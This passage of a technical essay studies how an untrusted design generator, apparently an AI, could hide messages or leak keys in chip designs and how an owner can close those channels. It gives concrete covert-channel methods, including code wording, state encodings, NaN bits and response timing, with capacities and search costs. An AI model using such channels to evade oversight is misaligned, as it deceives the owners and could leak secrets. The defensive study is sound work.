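2. The generator cannot fix a listed value.
3. The filling rule uses nothing that the generator controls.
4. The trusted tool's output depends on the function the generator submits, and not on how the generator writes it.

Suppose the specification allows exactly one output in every row that it doesn't leave open. The filling rule determines the open rows, so every design that passes the checks becomes the same completed function. If the same function always produces the same netlist, the generator can't influence the netlist either. This assumes that the specification also fixes the registers, their encoding and the clock cycle in which each output appears.

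Each condition is necessary. If the owner lists only 1,000 of Fern's 1,024 open bits, the generator still controls the other 24. If the list is complete but the generator may still write values in the listed places, it controls all 1,024. For example, under a rule that replaces every X with 0, it can write 1 to get a 1 and X to get a 0.

The filling rule can also give the generator some freedom back in less obvious ways. An owner might compute the random seed from the submitted file, so that anyone can repeat the filling. The generator could then add spaces to a comment and recompute the seed until the filling has the bits it needs. This would take about 16 attempts to control four bits, and about a million to control 20. A rule based on signal names has a similar problem. Suppose the tool fills signals whose names end in "_n" with 1 and all others with 0, so that active-low signals stay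 inactive. If the generator names the signals, it can choose each bit by choosing whether the name ends in "_n".

The generator's wording of the function matters most when the synthesis tool fills in X's while it optimises. The wording can then affect what the circuit does in the open case, as it did in the leaking version of Fern's module. If a separate program first replaces the X's with constants, the wording can affect only which gates the tool uses.

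### Canonical forms

A canonical form is the same for every description of a given function. A complete truth table is a canonical form, but the table for a function with 64 inputs would have 18 quintillion rows.

An ordered decision diagram is often far smaller. It is a graph in which each node tests one input and has one branch for 0 and one for 1, and every path tests the inputs in the same order. A program simplifies the diagram by merging identical nodes and deleting any node whose two branches lead to the same node. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that each function has exactly one fully simplified diagram for a given input order.

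For example, a generator could write a plain wire as "i2" or as "(i1 AND i2) OR ((NOT i1) AND i2)". The diagram for the longer version tests i1, then tests i2 on both branches. The two i2 nodes are identical, so they merge. Both branches of the i1 node now lead to the merged node, so the i1 node disappears. This leaves a single test of i2, which is also the diagram for the shorter version. A tool that builds its circuit from the diagram will produce the same netlist for both.

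The owner has to choose the input order. If the tool took it from the generator's code, the generator could choose among 16! orders for a function with 16 inputs, or about 44 bits of choice. The order also affects the diagram's size. For example, the diagram for a function with 16 pairs of inputs that outputs 1 if both inputs in at least one pair are 1 has 34 nodes if the order keeps each pair together, but 131,072 if all the first members come before all the second members.

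Bryant later proved that the diagram for multiplication grows exponentially under any variable order. Canonical diagrams can therefore work for small blocks and much control logic, but not for wide multipliers.

### How much practical tools depend on wording

Practical synthesis tools use rules of thumb to improve a circuit in many small steps. When several steps look equally good, a tool typically takes the one it finds first, as Fišer, Schmidt and Balcárek (2014) explain in *Sources of Bias in EDA Tools and Its Influence*. The order of lines in a file can therefore determine which step the tool takes, and each choice affects the later ones.

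They measured the effect by randomly reordering or renaming parts of benchmark circuits without changing what the circuits computed. They did this 10,000 times per circuit for Espresso, a program that simplifies two-level AND-OR logic, and 1,000 times for the other tools. The table shows how much smaller the best result was than the worst.

| Tool | What changed | Average difference | Largest difference |
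|---|---|---|---|
| Espresso | order of inputs and outputs | 2.1% | 43% |
| Espresso, exact mode | order of inputs and outputs | 0.2% | 6% |
| ABC, producing gates | order of inputs and outputs | 13.4% | 86% |
| ABC, producing lookup tables | order of inputs and outputs | 14.8% | 95% |
| Commercial tool 1 | order of inputs, outputs and gates | 0.2% | 17% |
| Commercial tool 1 | signal names | 9.6% | 51% |
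| Commercial tool 2 | order of inputs, outputs and gates | 9.2% | 67% |
| Commercial tool 2 | signal names | 0% | 0% |

Espresso's exact mode is much less sensitive because it guarantees the fewest AND terms. Some variation remains because solutions with the same number of terms can differ in other ways. The two commercial tools have almost opposite weaknesses, so a precaution that works for one tool may not work for another. Fišer and colleagues concluded that there seems to be no universal countermeasure.

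Across 100,000 random orderings, ABC built the circuit cordic with as few as 27 lookup tables and as many as 687. With the original file, it used 178.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Are logic synthesis tools robust?*, Puggelli, Welp and colleagues (2011) applied random rewrites to Verilog files and checked that the function stayed the same. The rewrites could reduce area by 2.5% on average and 11% at most, comparable to progress in synthesis algorithms at the time. *Automatic Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs* (2022) used 30 versions of each test design, made by renaming variables and swapping blocks of code. In *ROVER*, Coward, Constantinides and Drane (2024) report that such changes altered the area by up to 15% in their earlier tests.

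Current tools still have this problem. In *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout*, Gorodecky (2026) tested an arithmetic chip using a flow based on Yosys and ABC. Two separate sets of runs gave identical results, so the flow was deterministic, but swapping two blocks of code changed the chip's synthesised area by 0.6%.

The result also depends on the submitted circuit's structure, not only on its order and names. Near the end of synthesis, in a step called technology mapping, the tool covers the circuit with gates from the chip factory's library. According to *Mixed Structural Choice Operator* (2025), two networks that compute the same function but have different structures may produce significantly different results at this step. *Revisit Choice Network for Synthesis and Technology Mapping* (2025) explains why. The tool can match a small piece of logic to a library gate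 even if the logic has an unusual structure, but it selects the pieces one after another by their local cost, so it keeps the overall structure of the submitted circuit.

### What a choice of wording can carry

Suppose a generator can write the same function in *N* ways. A deterministic tool can turn these versions into at most *N* different netlists, so the generator controls at most log2 *N* bits of the result by choosing among them. A generator that can run the tool may get close to this limit by trial and error. For example, it might try versions until ten particular outputs come from chosen types of gate. If each output independently has an even chance of coming from the chosen type in each new version, this will take about 2^10, or 1,024, attempts.

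A generator is unlikely to run out of wordings. It can put just 20 independent blocks of code in 20! orders, or about 2^61. Computing time is a tighter limit. If each synthesis run takes a minute, controlling 20 bits takes about 17 hours on 1,000 computers, and controlling 40 bits takes a million times longer.

But the generator can control many more bits if the tool synthesises each module separately. The generator can then search for eight bits at a time, which takes about 256 runs of the tool per module. With 100 modules, it would control 800 bits after about 25,600 runs. An owner can make this harder by synthesising the modules together.

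The netlist sizes don't measure how many bits a generator could control in practice, because two netlists of the same size can differ. For the cordic circuit, a choice among 100,000 orderings carries at most 16.6 bits. The number of lookup tables alone carries at most 9.4 bits, since there are only 661 whole numbers from 27 to 687.

If the netlist passes an equivalence check against the filled RTL, these bits can't change what the chip computes. They could still carry a message to an accomplice who later sees the netlist, or select a circuit whose power consumption reveals more than usual.

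### Normalising the code and drawing seeds late

An owner can reduce *N* by rewriting the submitted code in a standard form before synthesis. A normalising program can delete comments and any instructions to the synthesis tool, replace internal signal names with serial numbers, and put statements in a standard order. It can number the signals as it traces back through the logic from the outputs listed in the specification, so that it doesn't rely on the generator's order.

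Names need to be removed deliberately, because they can survive extensive rewriting. ROVER, an RTL optimiser by Coward and colleagues, keeps some of the user's signal names in its output. This helps engineers follow the code, but an untrusted generator could use the names to pass on arbitrary text.

Normalising names and order leaves the structure alone, so an adder may still pass carries along one bit at a time or compute them in parallel. Removing structure as well can make the synthesised circuit much larger. Schmidt and Fišer found that synthesis performs badly once a circuit has lost the structure its designer gave it. Schmidt's *On Quality in Experimental Evaluation* describes cases where an artificial structure had replaced the original and the synthesised circuits were orders of magnitude larger than necessary. Completely obscuring the structure can also greatly enlarge the input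 file. Fišer and Schmidt, who report this effect, note that such files don't occur in practice, but a normaliser that discarded all structure could create them.

Most academic synthesis tools are fully deterministic, and so were all the commercial tools known to Fišer and Schmidt when they wrote *How Much Randomness Makes a Tool Randomized?*. To make their output harder to predict, the owner can draw a random seed after the generator submits its design and use it to shuffle the names and the order of statements. The generator can still test different structures in advance, but it can no longer predict how the tool will break ties.

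On average, shuffling should make the circuit little or no worse. Fišer and colleagues found that, across a whole benchmark set, the original ordering gave results within a few tenths of a percent of the average for random orderings. The owner can also try several seeds and keep the best circuit. Fišer and Schmidt's experiments suggested that randomised algorithms could outperform deterministic ones.

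Drawing the seed after submission has two limits. Some structural choices, such as an unusual multiplication method, show up in the netlist whatever the seed. The generator also regains some control if it can see the result and resubmit, because each submission draws a new seed. Sixteen attempts give it up to four bits of control. The owner can prevent this by keeping the netlist secret from the generator and basing error messages only on checks made before the seed is drawn.

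### Messages that pass through an honest tool

Watermarking research provides measured evidence that an honest tool can embed someone else's message in its output. A company that sells circuit designs may want to hide a signature in them so that it can prove ownership if somebody copies them. In *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection*, Kahng, Lach and colleagues (2001) do this without modifying the design software, by converting the signature into extra constraints and adding them to the problem the software solves. The solution satisfies the original requirements and also carries the signature.

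One small example is a logic puzzle with 14 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses that must all hold. It has 556 solutions. Each letter of the alphabet stands for a variable or its opposite, so every three letters of a signature form a new clause. A 113-character signature adds 38 clauses and leaves only two solutions, so an unmodified solver has to return one of them.

The chance of picking one of the two solutions that fit the signature, without knowing the signature, is 2 in 556, or 0.36%. This is the probability of coincidence, the chance that an unmarked solution would fit the signature equally well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the strength of the mark in bits, here about eight. The message is much longer, but the puzzle has too few solutions to encode all of it.

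Larger designs have room for much stronger marks. Suppose there are *C* constraints, an unmarked design satisfies each with probability *p*, and the finished design fails *b* of them. If the constraints are independent, the probability of coincidence is

P = Σ (from *i* = 0 to *b*) of (*C* choose *i*) × *p*^(*C*−*i*) × (1−*p*)^*i*

If 50 constraints each have an even chance of being met by coincidence, the probability that all of them are met is 2^−50, or about one in a quadrillion. The probability that at most five fail is still only about one in 475 million, which makes the mark 29 bits strong. A message can therefore survive some disturbance.

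Kahng and colleagues tested marks of this kind on industrial layouts with commercial tools. They report that marking where gates sit caused essentially no loss of quality. In a design with strict timing targets, marks that used 224, 448 and 896 gates did not slow the circuit.

A conference paper by the same group, *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, describes a simpler place to hide a message. Reprogrammable chips have settings for every output of every logic block, and the settings for outputs that the design doesn't use are effectively don't-care bits. In one family of chips, the number of these bits ranged from 30 (in the smallest model, with 1% of its outputs unused) to 2,457 (in the largest, with 20% unused). Writing a message there doesn't increase the design's area or reduce its speed.

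These experiments show how much room a design has for messages. They don't show that a generator could use that room by writing RTL alone, because Kahng and colleagues could add constraints to the tool's input or edit its output. A generator that wrote the constraint files and tool scripts could use the watermarking method directly, so an owner should write those independently.

The research also suggests how to remove a message. When the team made small random changes to marked layouts, the quality fell much faster than the strength of the mark, but solving the problem again from scratch removed the mark entirely. They argue that this is usually impractical for a thief, who would have to repeat all the later design stages. The owner of a new chip has to run those stages anyway, so it is better to synthesise from normalised code than to accept a finished netlist and try to remove a message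 from it. Normalising also renumbers the design's parts, which the researchers warn can defeat a mark that relies on the numbering.

### Active wardens

Network engineers use a similar defence called an active warden, a device that alters passing data packets to destroy any messages hidden in their unused or arbitrary fields. The name comes from a 1983 puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which two prisoners exchange letters through a warden.

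For example, packets in TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, contain a 16-bit "urgent pointer" that the receiver uses only if a flag called URG is 1. The owner's list would record this as the pair (urgent pointer, URG is 0). A warden can write 0 in the field whenever the flag is 0, just as an override replaces an open value at the edge of a circuit.

Other fields have a purpose even though their exact value is arbitrary. Each side of a TCP connection chooses a 32-bit starting number and counts the data it sends from there. Changing that number in only one packet would break the connection, so the warden has to choose a new number and adjust every later packet to match. Similarly, a normaliser renames a signal everywhere it appears.

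A chip's owner has to clean a design only once, before manufacture, but a warden has to keep working for as long as the network runs, because a million packets with free urgent pointers can carry 16 million bits. But the basic TCP header is only 20 bytes long and has a public specification, so its unused fields are fairly easy to list. A chip's specification is likely to have many more gaps that nobody has listed.

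### Does this remove what makes the generator useful?

Taken literally, the four conditions make the generator almost redundant. If the specification and the filling rule determine the function, and the function determines the netlist, a tool that is powerful enough could produce the netlist without the generator. People use a generator because many circuits compute the same function and some are much better than others.

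A tool that reduced every design to a canonical form would erase design differences that can greatly improve area or speed. In one of Coward and colleagues' tests, a circuit multiplied two numbers and then shifted the result. Reordering these operations allowed a smaller multiplier and cut the area by 63% at the fastest speed both versions could reach. Gorodecky redesigned a unit that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so that it never had to compute one long sum. This shortened the slowest path through the unit by 20% and through the whole chip by 14%, but increased the chip's area by 4.5–11%.

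Arguably, the owner only has to remove choices that have no engineering value. In Gorodecky's work, the new arithmetic made the chip faster, while swapping two blocks of code only changed how the tool broke ties. Normalising would keep the new arithmetic and discard the swap.

*ChipSeek* (2025) provides some support for this reply. It describes a language model trained to write efficient Verilog. The model kept its advantage over other methods when the researchers changed the gate library, the synthesis tool and the optimisation settings. They attribute the gains to better structure rather than to the quirks of one tool. If they are right, shuffling names and statements should preserve most of the benefit.

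The reply works well for open values, names and order, but less well for structure, because a useful choice can also carry a message. Gorodecky doesn't treat area differences below about 1% on the whole chip as real. An owner who follows that rule would consider all designs within 1% of the best equally good, so a generator could choose freely among them. The watermarking results suggest there are many such designs, since marks of up to 896 gates did no measurable harm.

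One way to limit the generator's freedom is to let a trusted tool make the structural choices. Suppose a chip has 50 arithmetic units and the owner approves eight possible structures for each. If the generator picks the structures, it has 150 bits of freedom, three for each unit. It has no freedom in these choices if the tool instead tries all eight structures and keeps the best, breaking ties with a random seed chosen after the generator has finished.

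ROVER shows that a conventional program can find many good structures itself. It uses an e-graph, a data structure that stores many equivalent versions of an expression, and selects the version with the lowest estimated cost. On a graphics circuit from Intel, its results were comparable to an expert's hand-optimised design. At the fastest speed both versions of a circuit could reach, it made six of nine test circuits smaller and three larger, two of those three by 40%.

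The trusted tool can find only the structures that its built-in rewriting rules lead to, so a generator may still find better ones. An owner can accept a new structure from the generator when the measured gain is well above the tool's noise, and use the trusted tool's choice everywhere else. The generator's remaining freedom is then small enough to estimate. If the owner accepts ten such structures, and the generator could have offered about 1,000 equally good alternatives to each, the generator keeps roughly 100 bits of freedom.

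## What can still be hidden in encodings?

A specification defines a controller's behaviour but rarely fixes which bit pattern in the state register represents each state. The generator chooses these patterns when it writes the RTL, and replacing every X does not change them. The generator also chooses how the circuit represents numbers internally. Even for outputs, a standard sometimes allows several bit patterns for the same value.

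### Counting state codes

The SHA-256 controller described earlier has seven states. If a three-bit register holds the state, the first state can have any of the eight codes, the second any of the remaining seven, and so on. That gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 40,320 codings. For *m* states in *n* bits, the University of Washington's *Choices for state encoding*, a lecture slide, gives the number of codings as

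(2^*n*)! / (2^*n* − *m*)!

| States | Register bits | Possible codings | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,680 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 43,680 | 15.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 38 | 6 | about 2^208 | 208 |

The 38-state controller leaves 26 of its 64 codes unused, and the generator also chooses which 26. Fern's cryptographic processor has 39 states, which can be assigned codes in about 2^212 ways.

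To send a message this way, the generator and an accomplice must first agree on how to number the codings. The generator then uses the coding whose number is the message. Fifteen bits are enough for three letters, and 208 bits are enough for 26 eight-bit characters.

Engineers looking for the cheapest circuit generally treat codings as the same if they differ only in the order of the register bits or in which bits are inverted, as Rhyne and Noe explain in *On the Number of Distinct State Assignments for a Sequential Machine*. Three bits have six orders and eight patterns of inversion, so this divides 40,320 by 48 and leaves 840 codings, or 9.7 bits of information. But an observer who can tell the register bits apart and knows which voltage means 1 can still read all 15 bits.

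The usual equivalence check matches the registers of the netlist with those of the RTL. If the synthesis tool changed the codes, its netlist would normally fail this check, so the codes the generator chose usually stay in the design.

### Who can read the choice

A message hidden in the choice of encoding can't leave the chip unless somebody can observe the state register or its effects. An employee at the chip factory could read the codes from the netlist. The message could contain only information the generator had at design time, such as text from files it read.

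Many chips contain scan chains, which connect the registers in a line so that engineers can shift their contents out through a debug port when testing the finished chip. The chain itself can also hold a message. Dunbar describes marking each copy of a chip by inverting some of the connections between neighbouring registers. Anyone with access to the debug port can detect the inversions. Design tools normally add the chain after synthesis, so a generator that writes only RTL could not hide a message this way.

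Power measurements don't need a port. *Identification of IP control units by state encoding and side channel verification* (Jung, Bossuet and colleagues, 2016) proposes a contactless method for verifying a mark in a controller.

The generator fixes the state codes before anyone loads a secret key into the chip, so the codes can't contain the key, but they can make it easier to infer from power measurements. Suppose a controller in state 000 moves to one state if the next key bit is 0 and to another if it is 1. If those two states have the codes 001 and 010, either move flips one register bit. If the second code is 111 instead, a key bit of 1 flips three bits and draws more power. The controller's outputs are the same with both codings.

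An attacker who injects faults can also learn something about the codes, because they determine where the controller goes when one register bit flips.

### Marks in state machines

State machines can also hold watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies the customer who received a particular copy of a design. Research on both shows how much hidden information a state machine can carry.

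When the trusted tool fills in the don't-care values, it removes some of the room for hiding information. *Watermarking-Based Copyright Protection of Sequential Functions* (Torunoglu and Charbon, 2000) embeds a watermark by adding transitions for inputs that the specification leaves undefined. The owner later checks for the watermark by applying a secret input sequence and examining the outputs. Larger machines generally needed less extra area for a comparable level of confidence.

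Dunbar calculates how many bits these missing transitions could hide. Each can lead to any of the machine's *S* states, so *t* missing transitions can hold *t* × log2 *S* bits. The benchmark machine bbara has 96 missing transitions and 16 states, which gives 384 bits. Another, planet, has 2,048 missing transitions and 64 states, which gives 12,288 bits. Dunbar warns that specifying all the missing transitions can greatly increase the cost of the circuit, so many of these choices are impractical. If the owner lists the transitions as open and the trusted tool fills them, the generator can't hide anything in them.

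Additional states are harder to remove. Koushanfar and Alkabani, in *Provably Secure Obfuscation of Diverse Watermarks for Sequential Circuits*, combine the original machine with a small second one that reaches its final state only after a secret input sequence. The combined circuit keeps the original's input-output behaviour, and the owner verifies the mark by reading registers. The table shows how much area the marks added to four of their nine test circuits:

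| Circuit | Registers | 4 watermarks | 8 watermarks | 16 watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1423 | 74 | 178% | 381% | 859% |
| s5378 | 164 | 30% | 73% | 173% |
| s15850 | 597 | 15% | 37% | 87% |
| s35932 | 1,728 | 5% | 11% | 26% |

The marks lengthened the slowest path by no more than 3.5% on average. Koushanfar and Alkabani note that control logic typically makes up less than 1% of a design, so even doubling it adds little to the total area. An owner who checked only the total area of a large chip could easily miss the addition.

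A mark can also be hidden in the state codes themselves, as in *State encoding watermarking for field authentication of sequential circuit intellectual property* (Zhang and Chang, 2012), which leaves the machine's states and transitions unchanged. This is the closest published method to what a generator could do after the trusted tool has filled in every don't-care value.

### Internal don't-cares

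A fully specified circuit still contains internal don't-cares, and these can hold messages too. One of Dunbar's examples computes

F = (A AND B) AND (C OR D)

Suppose a designer also connects the output of the OR gate to the first AND gate, as a third input. If the OR gate outputs 1, the extra input has no effect. If it outputs 0, F is 0 anyway. The connection therefore never changes F, and its presence or absence can represent one bit.

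In a 3,544-gate benchmark circuit for DES encryption, Dunbar found 782 places for such changes. Some places offered several options, so together they could hold about 1,439 bits. Using all of them increased the area by 12% and the delay by 75%. Such a slowdown would be hard to miss, but smaller messages slow the circuit much less. Across the benchmarks, about half of the fingerprint capacity remained on average when Dunbar limited the added delay to 10%, and about a fifth remained at 1%.

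Dunbar also swapped gates for others whose outputs differ only on inputs that never occur. For example, NAND and XOR differ only when both inputs are 0, so one can replace the other wherever that never happens. This method made room for a 324-bit fingerprint in a version of the DES circuit and increased its area by 11%. To read either kind of fingerprint, someone has to examine the circuit's gates, for example by opening the chip.

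Trojans can also hide behind internal don't-cares, even in a fully specified design, so filling in the external don't-cares is not enough to rule them out.

But strong optimisation removes many of these Trojans. Hu and colleagues inserted test cases into 11 benchmark circuits and applied several of ABC's optimisations. The best one removed all 6,510 cases that relied on impossible input patterns and 83% of the 3,631 that relied on values with no observable effect. Weaker optimisations left many more in place.

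Merging a design's modules before optimisation can also help remove hidden logic. In one test case, Yosys and Xilinx's Vivado removed it only when they merged the modules, while Synopsys's Design Compiler kept it either way.

Hu and colleagues suggest two further checks. Information-flow tracking traces where secret data could travel, including through states that the circuit should never reach. Frequency sweeping raises a finished chip's clock speed in steps to check for unexpected timing behaviour.

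Strong optimisation can also remove the redundant logic that security chips use to detect faults, so an owner could optimise the generator's code first and add the protective logic afterwards.

### Several bit patterns for one output value

An encoding that appears at an ordinary output, such as a floating-point number, needs no special observer. In the 32-bit format of IEEE 754, one bit holds the sign, eight the exponent and 23 the fraction. If all the exponent bits are 1 and the fraction is not zero, the value is "not a number" (NaN), the result of an invalid calculation such as 0 divided by 0.

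In the 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,214 bit patterns represent NaN ("not a number"). An invalid calculation normally returns a "quiet" NaN, in which the first fraction bit is 1. The sign and the other 22 fraction bits can vary, which leaves 23 free bits, or 52 in the 64-bit format. An arithmetic unit could put part of a secret in these bits every time a program divided 0 by 0, and the program could read it with ordinary instructions. Three 64-bit results could hold a 128-bit key.

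IEEE 754 leaves some bits of a NaN free so that they can carry information about what went wrong, and untampered processors set them differently. Dividing 0 by 0 normally gives a NaN with a sign bit of 1 on an Intel processor, whereas the sign bit is 0 on a processor that follows RISC-V, an open instruction-set standard.

RISC-V removes the choice of NaN encoding for arithmetic. With few exceptions, a floating-point operation that produces a NaN must produce the canonical one, which has a sign bit of 0, a first fraction bit of 1 and zeros in the rest of the fraction (7fc00000 in hexadecimal for the 32-bit format). Any other pattern is an error that an equivalence check can detect. Instructions that only copy a value must preserve any NaN they receive, so the processor has no choice there either.

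The rule is safer, but it gives up the diagnostic information. The designers explain in the RISC-V manual that preserving this information would have needed more hardware, and that portable programs could not rely on it anyway because the standard makes it optional.

Other formats would lose more from such a rule. A data compressor often replaces a repeated phrase with a reference to an earlier copy. If there are two earlier copies, it can refer to either, and each choice can carry one hidden bit. The owner could require a reference to the nearest copy, but a complete rule would also have to settle every other choice the compressor makes, including those that help make files smaller.

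### Letting the trusted tool choose the codes

An owner can't count on finding a message hidden in a state machine. Lewandowski (2013), in *A Novel Method For Watermarking Sequential Circuits*, argues that several kinds of attack on a watermark, including searching for the hidden functionality, are computationally infeasible. It is easier to erase the message by having the trusted tool assign new codes:

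1. The tool reads the states and transitions from the RTL.
2. It fills the open outputs and next states of the normal states.
3. It deletes states that the machine can't reach from reset, and merges states that no input sequence can tell apart.
4. It numbers the remaining states in the order in which a fixed search from the reset state finds them.
5. It converts each number to a code by a fixed rule, and sends the unused codes to a safe state.

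A fully specified machine has only one smallest version, apart from the names of its states. The new codes therefore depend only on what the machine does, and the generator's choice falls from 15 or 208 bits to zero. The don't-care values have to be filled in before states are merged because an incompletely specified machine can have several smallest versions.

A thief trying to remove a watermark has a harder task than an owner trying to remove hidden information from a new design. Torunoglu and Charbon note that recovering the state graph from a netlist is an NP-complete problem, but that their method doesn't stop someone with the original specification from rebuilding the machine. The owner of a new design has both the specification and readable RTL. According to *Information Hiding in Finite State Machine* (2004), changing a machine's hidden properties means redoing the later design stages,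 as it does for marks in layouts, but an owner who assigns the codes before synthesis hasn't reached those stages yet.

A new encoding can make the circuit larger or smaller. According to the University of Washington slide, nobody knows a practical algorithm that always finds the best encoding, so designers use rules of thumb. A trusted tool can use them too, but a generator that has tried many encodings may have found a better one. The fixed rule must also preserve any fault protection the owner wants. One-hot encoding makes the rule simple, but a 38-state controller then needs 38 register bits instead of six.

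Verification needs one extra step, since the registers in the two versions no longer match. Let *T* convert an old code to the new one. The checker proves that *T* converts the old reset state to the new one, and that for every reachable state *s* and input *i*,

new next state(*T*(*s*), *i*) = *T*(old next state(*s*, *i*))

It also proves that the outputs agree. Engineers need a copy of *T* as well, to interpret the state register when they debug the chip.

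### Data registers and number formats

Listing every state is practical for a controller with 38 states, but a single 32-bit data register has more than four billion possible states. The generator could store each value XORed with a constant and apply the same XOR when reading it back. The outputs would not change, and the constant could carry 32 bits of hidden information.

The trusted tool can remove this trick without listing any states. It inverts every register bit that resets to 1, along with the logic that reads and writes the bit, so that every register resets to 0. The stored values are then the same whatever constant the generator chose. But this works only for inversions. A generator could instead multiply each value by an odd constant, which is also reversible and leaves a reset value of 0 unchanged. That would need a lot of extra logic, so an owner who measured the area of each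 module would be more likely to notice it.

Redundant registers are harder to deal with because legitimate designs contain them too. A queue can store its read position, its write position and the number of items it holds. The write position follows from the other two, so a tool could delete that register and calculate the position when needed. But it would first have to discover this relationship and prove that it holds in every state the queue can reach. Deleting the register might also slow the queue, since designers often store a value to avoid calculating it again.

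The extra states that Koushanfar and Alkabani add raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Merging equivalent states should in principle remove them, because they do not affect the outputs, but no tool can list the states of a circuit with 1,728 registers.

Some designs use a redundant number format for speed. In carry-save form, a circuit stores a number as two parts that add up to it, which postpones the slow step of passing carries from one end of the number to the other. A 32-bit value has about four billion such pairs if the circuit ignores overflow. The tool could add the two parts after every step to get a unique result, but this would bring back the slow carry step that the format avoids.

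Elliptic-curve processors involve a similar trade-off. Many store a point (*x*, *y*) as three numbers (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), where *x* = *X*/*Z* and *y* = *Y*/*Z*. Multiplying all three by the same nonzero number gives another representation of the same point. This format lets the processor postpone division, which is slow, until the end of the calculation. Forcing *Z* to be 1 after every step would require a division each time.

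The final *x* and *y* are the same for every representation, so the processor removes the generator's choice when it converts the answer. An owner can therefore require a single format at the edge of each module and allow any format inside, as long as no observer can read the internal registers or measure their effects. For a chip with a scan chain, this means disabling access to the chain before the chip leaves the owner's control.

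## What can still be hidden in timing?

A specification usually defines a circuit's output values but often not the clock cycle in which they appear. The choice of cycle is another don't-care, and it can leak a secret even if every output value is correct. Processors are the best-known case. As Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) note in *Granite*, an instruction set defines the result of each instruction but not how many cycles the instruction takes.

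Designers rarely write the freedom to choose when a unit answers as an X, because an X means that a signal may be 0 or 1 in a particular cycle. Suppose a unit has eight cycles to answer a request and raises a valid signal when it answers. The signal may be 1 only when the answer is ready, and it must be 1 in at least one of the eight cycles. If the designer wrote X for the signal in the first seven cycles, a synthesis tool could set it to 1 before there was an answer. The RTL therefore contains ordinary logic that determines when the unit answers, and the trusted tool has no X to fill.

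The gap also appears in tests. In the serial-port controller that Fern studied, the test suite usually accepted an interrupt signal at any point within 10 clock cycles.

### Eight cycles to answer

A unit that may answer in any of eight cycles can convey up to three bits (log2 8) with each answer. If three different bits of a key determine the cycle of each answer, anyone who can time the answers learns a 128-bit key after 43 of them. The observer could be an ordinary program that sends requests and counts the cycles until each answer arrives.

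A unit that always answers in cycle 3 reveals nothing about the key through its timing. Its designer's choice of that cycle from eight can encode three bits in total, fixed before anyone loads a key. If the designer can choose a cycle separately for each value of a 16-bit input, the choices can encode 196,608 bits (three for each of 65,536 values), even if the design contains no don't-care values (X).

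The trusted tool can close the channel with an override that controls when an answer appears. It adds a register that holds each answer and a counter that releases it in the eighth cycle. If the unit's answers were evenly spread over the eight cycles, the average delay rises from 4.5 cycles to 8. Releasing answers at a few permitted cycles costs less but leaves part of the channel open:

| Permitted cycles | Most bits per answer | Average delay in cycles |
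|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

A unit that handles one request at a time also has lower throughput, since it can't start the next request until it has released the previous answer.

### Ready and valid signals

On many on-chip buses, the receiver raises a "ready" signal when it can accept data. The transfer happens in a cycle when both this signal and the sender's valid signal are 1.

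Forcing the data lines to 0 while valid is low removes the stolen data that Fern hid in idle cycles, but the sender can still choose when to raise valid, and the receiver can choose when to raise ready. A memory could leak a secret by answering one cycle late whenever the next bit is 1. Fern notes that test systems often count and log all valid transfers, but a late transfer changes neither the count nor the data.

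Unlike Fern's idle-cycle channel, a timing channel needs no second compromised component, because the component that made the request can measure the delay itself.

The observer may not need to take part in the transfer. *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection* (2023) covers a whole microcontroller, in which a victim's activity can affect shared parts such as the control registers of the bus. If two programs share a bus, one program's transfer can delay the other's. An override on one unit's output would not control that delay.

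### Writing the cycle into the specification

The owner can remove the choice of timing by specifying the exact cycle in which each answer must appear. A check against that specification then rejects any other timing, whether or not it depends on a secret.

However, someone has to pick the number of cycles before the design exists. A number that is too high delays every answer needlessly, while one that is too low may be impossible for any circuit to meet at the required clock speed. The owner could instead let the generator propose one fixed number, review it, and add it to the specification. For the eight-cycle unit, this gives the generator three bits of choice only once, and rewards it for finding a faster design.

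This works well for a multiplier or an encryption unit. It would be far harder for a processor, where an instruction's timing can depend on earlier instructions, memory and interrupts. An exact specification of that timing would contain much of the processor's design.

### Letting a trusted tool schedule the operations

High-level synthesis starts from an algorithm instead of RTL. The tool decides which operations to carry out in each clock cycle, a step called scheduling. An untrusted generator could submit only the algorithm, and a trusted scheduler could choose the cycle for each operation.

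A fixed schedule gives the same delay for every input if the algorithm always performs the same operations. If the algorithm contains a branch or loop that depends on a secret, the scheduler has to make every path take equally long, so it needs to know which inputs are secret.

There is little published evidence for this remedy. *PASCAL* (2020) describes a design flow meant to resist timing attacks. It cites a 2016 conference paper on making high-level synthesis aware of such attacks and another on having it enforce limits on timing-sensitive information flow. Neither title indicates that the paper considers a hostile algorithm author.

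There is better evidence on how much a schedule can carry if the trusted tool does not choose it. Megerian, Drinić and Potkonjak, in *Watermarking Integer Linear Programming Solutions*, count the schedules for a small calculation with 11 operations. Some operations need the results of others, which limits their order. With eight steps available there are still 44,715 valid schedules, enough to encode 15 bits. The number depends strongly on the time allowed:

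| Steps available | Fewest arithmetic units needed | Schedules | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 155 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 2 | 4,175 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 44,715 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,435,227 | 20.5 |
| 11 | 1 | 6,944 | 12.8 |

The number falls at 11 steps because a single arithmetic unit is then enough, and each operation needs a step to itself.

Like Kahng and colleagues, Megerian and colleagues embed a signature by adding constraints to the problem, such as "operation 8 must happen in step 7". Four such constraints cut the 44,715 schedules to seven. Megerian and colleagues also marked seven larger programs with 658 to 1,755 operations. By the measure used earlier for watermarks, signatures of about 4,000 bits gave marks 66 to 252 bits strong. Signatures four times as long gave 153 to 960 bits, although the solver could not handle one of the programs. The extra constraints lengthened the solver's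 running time by at most 2.5%.

Like messages in state codes, these marks can hold only what was known at design time. To read them, someone would normally need the netlist or measurements of the chip.

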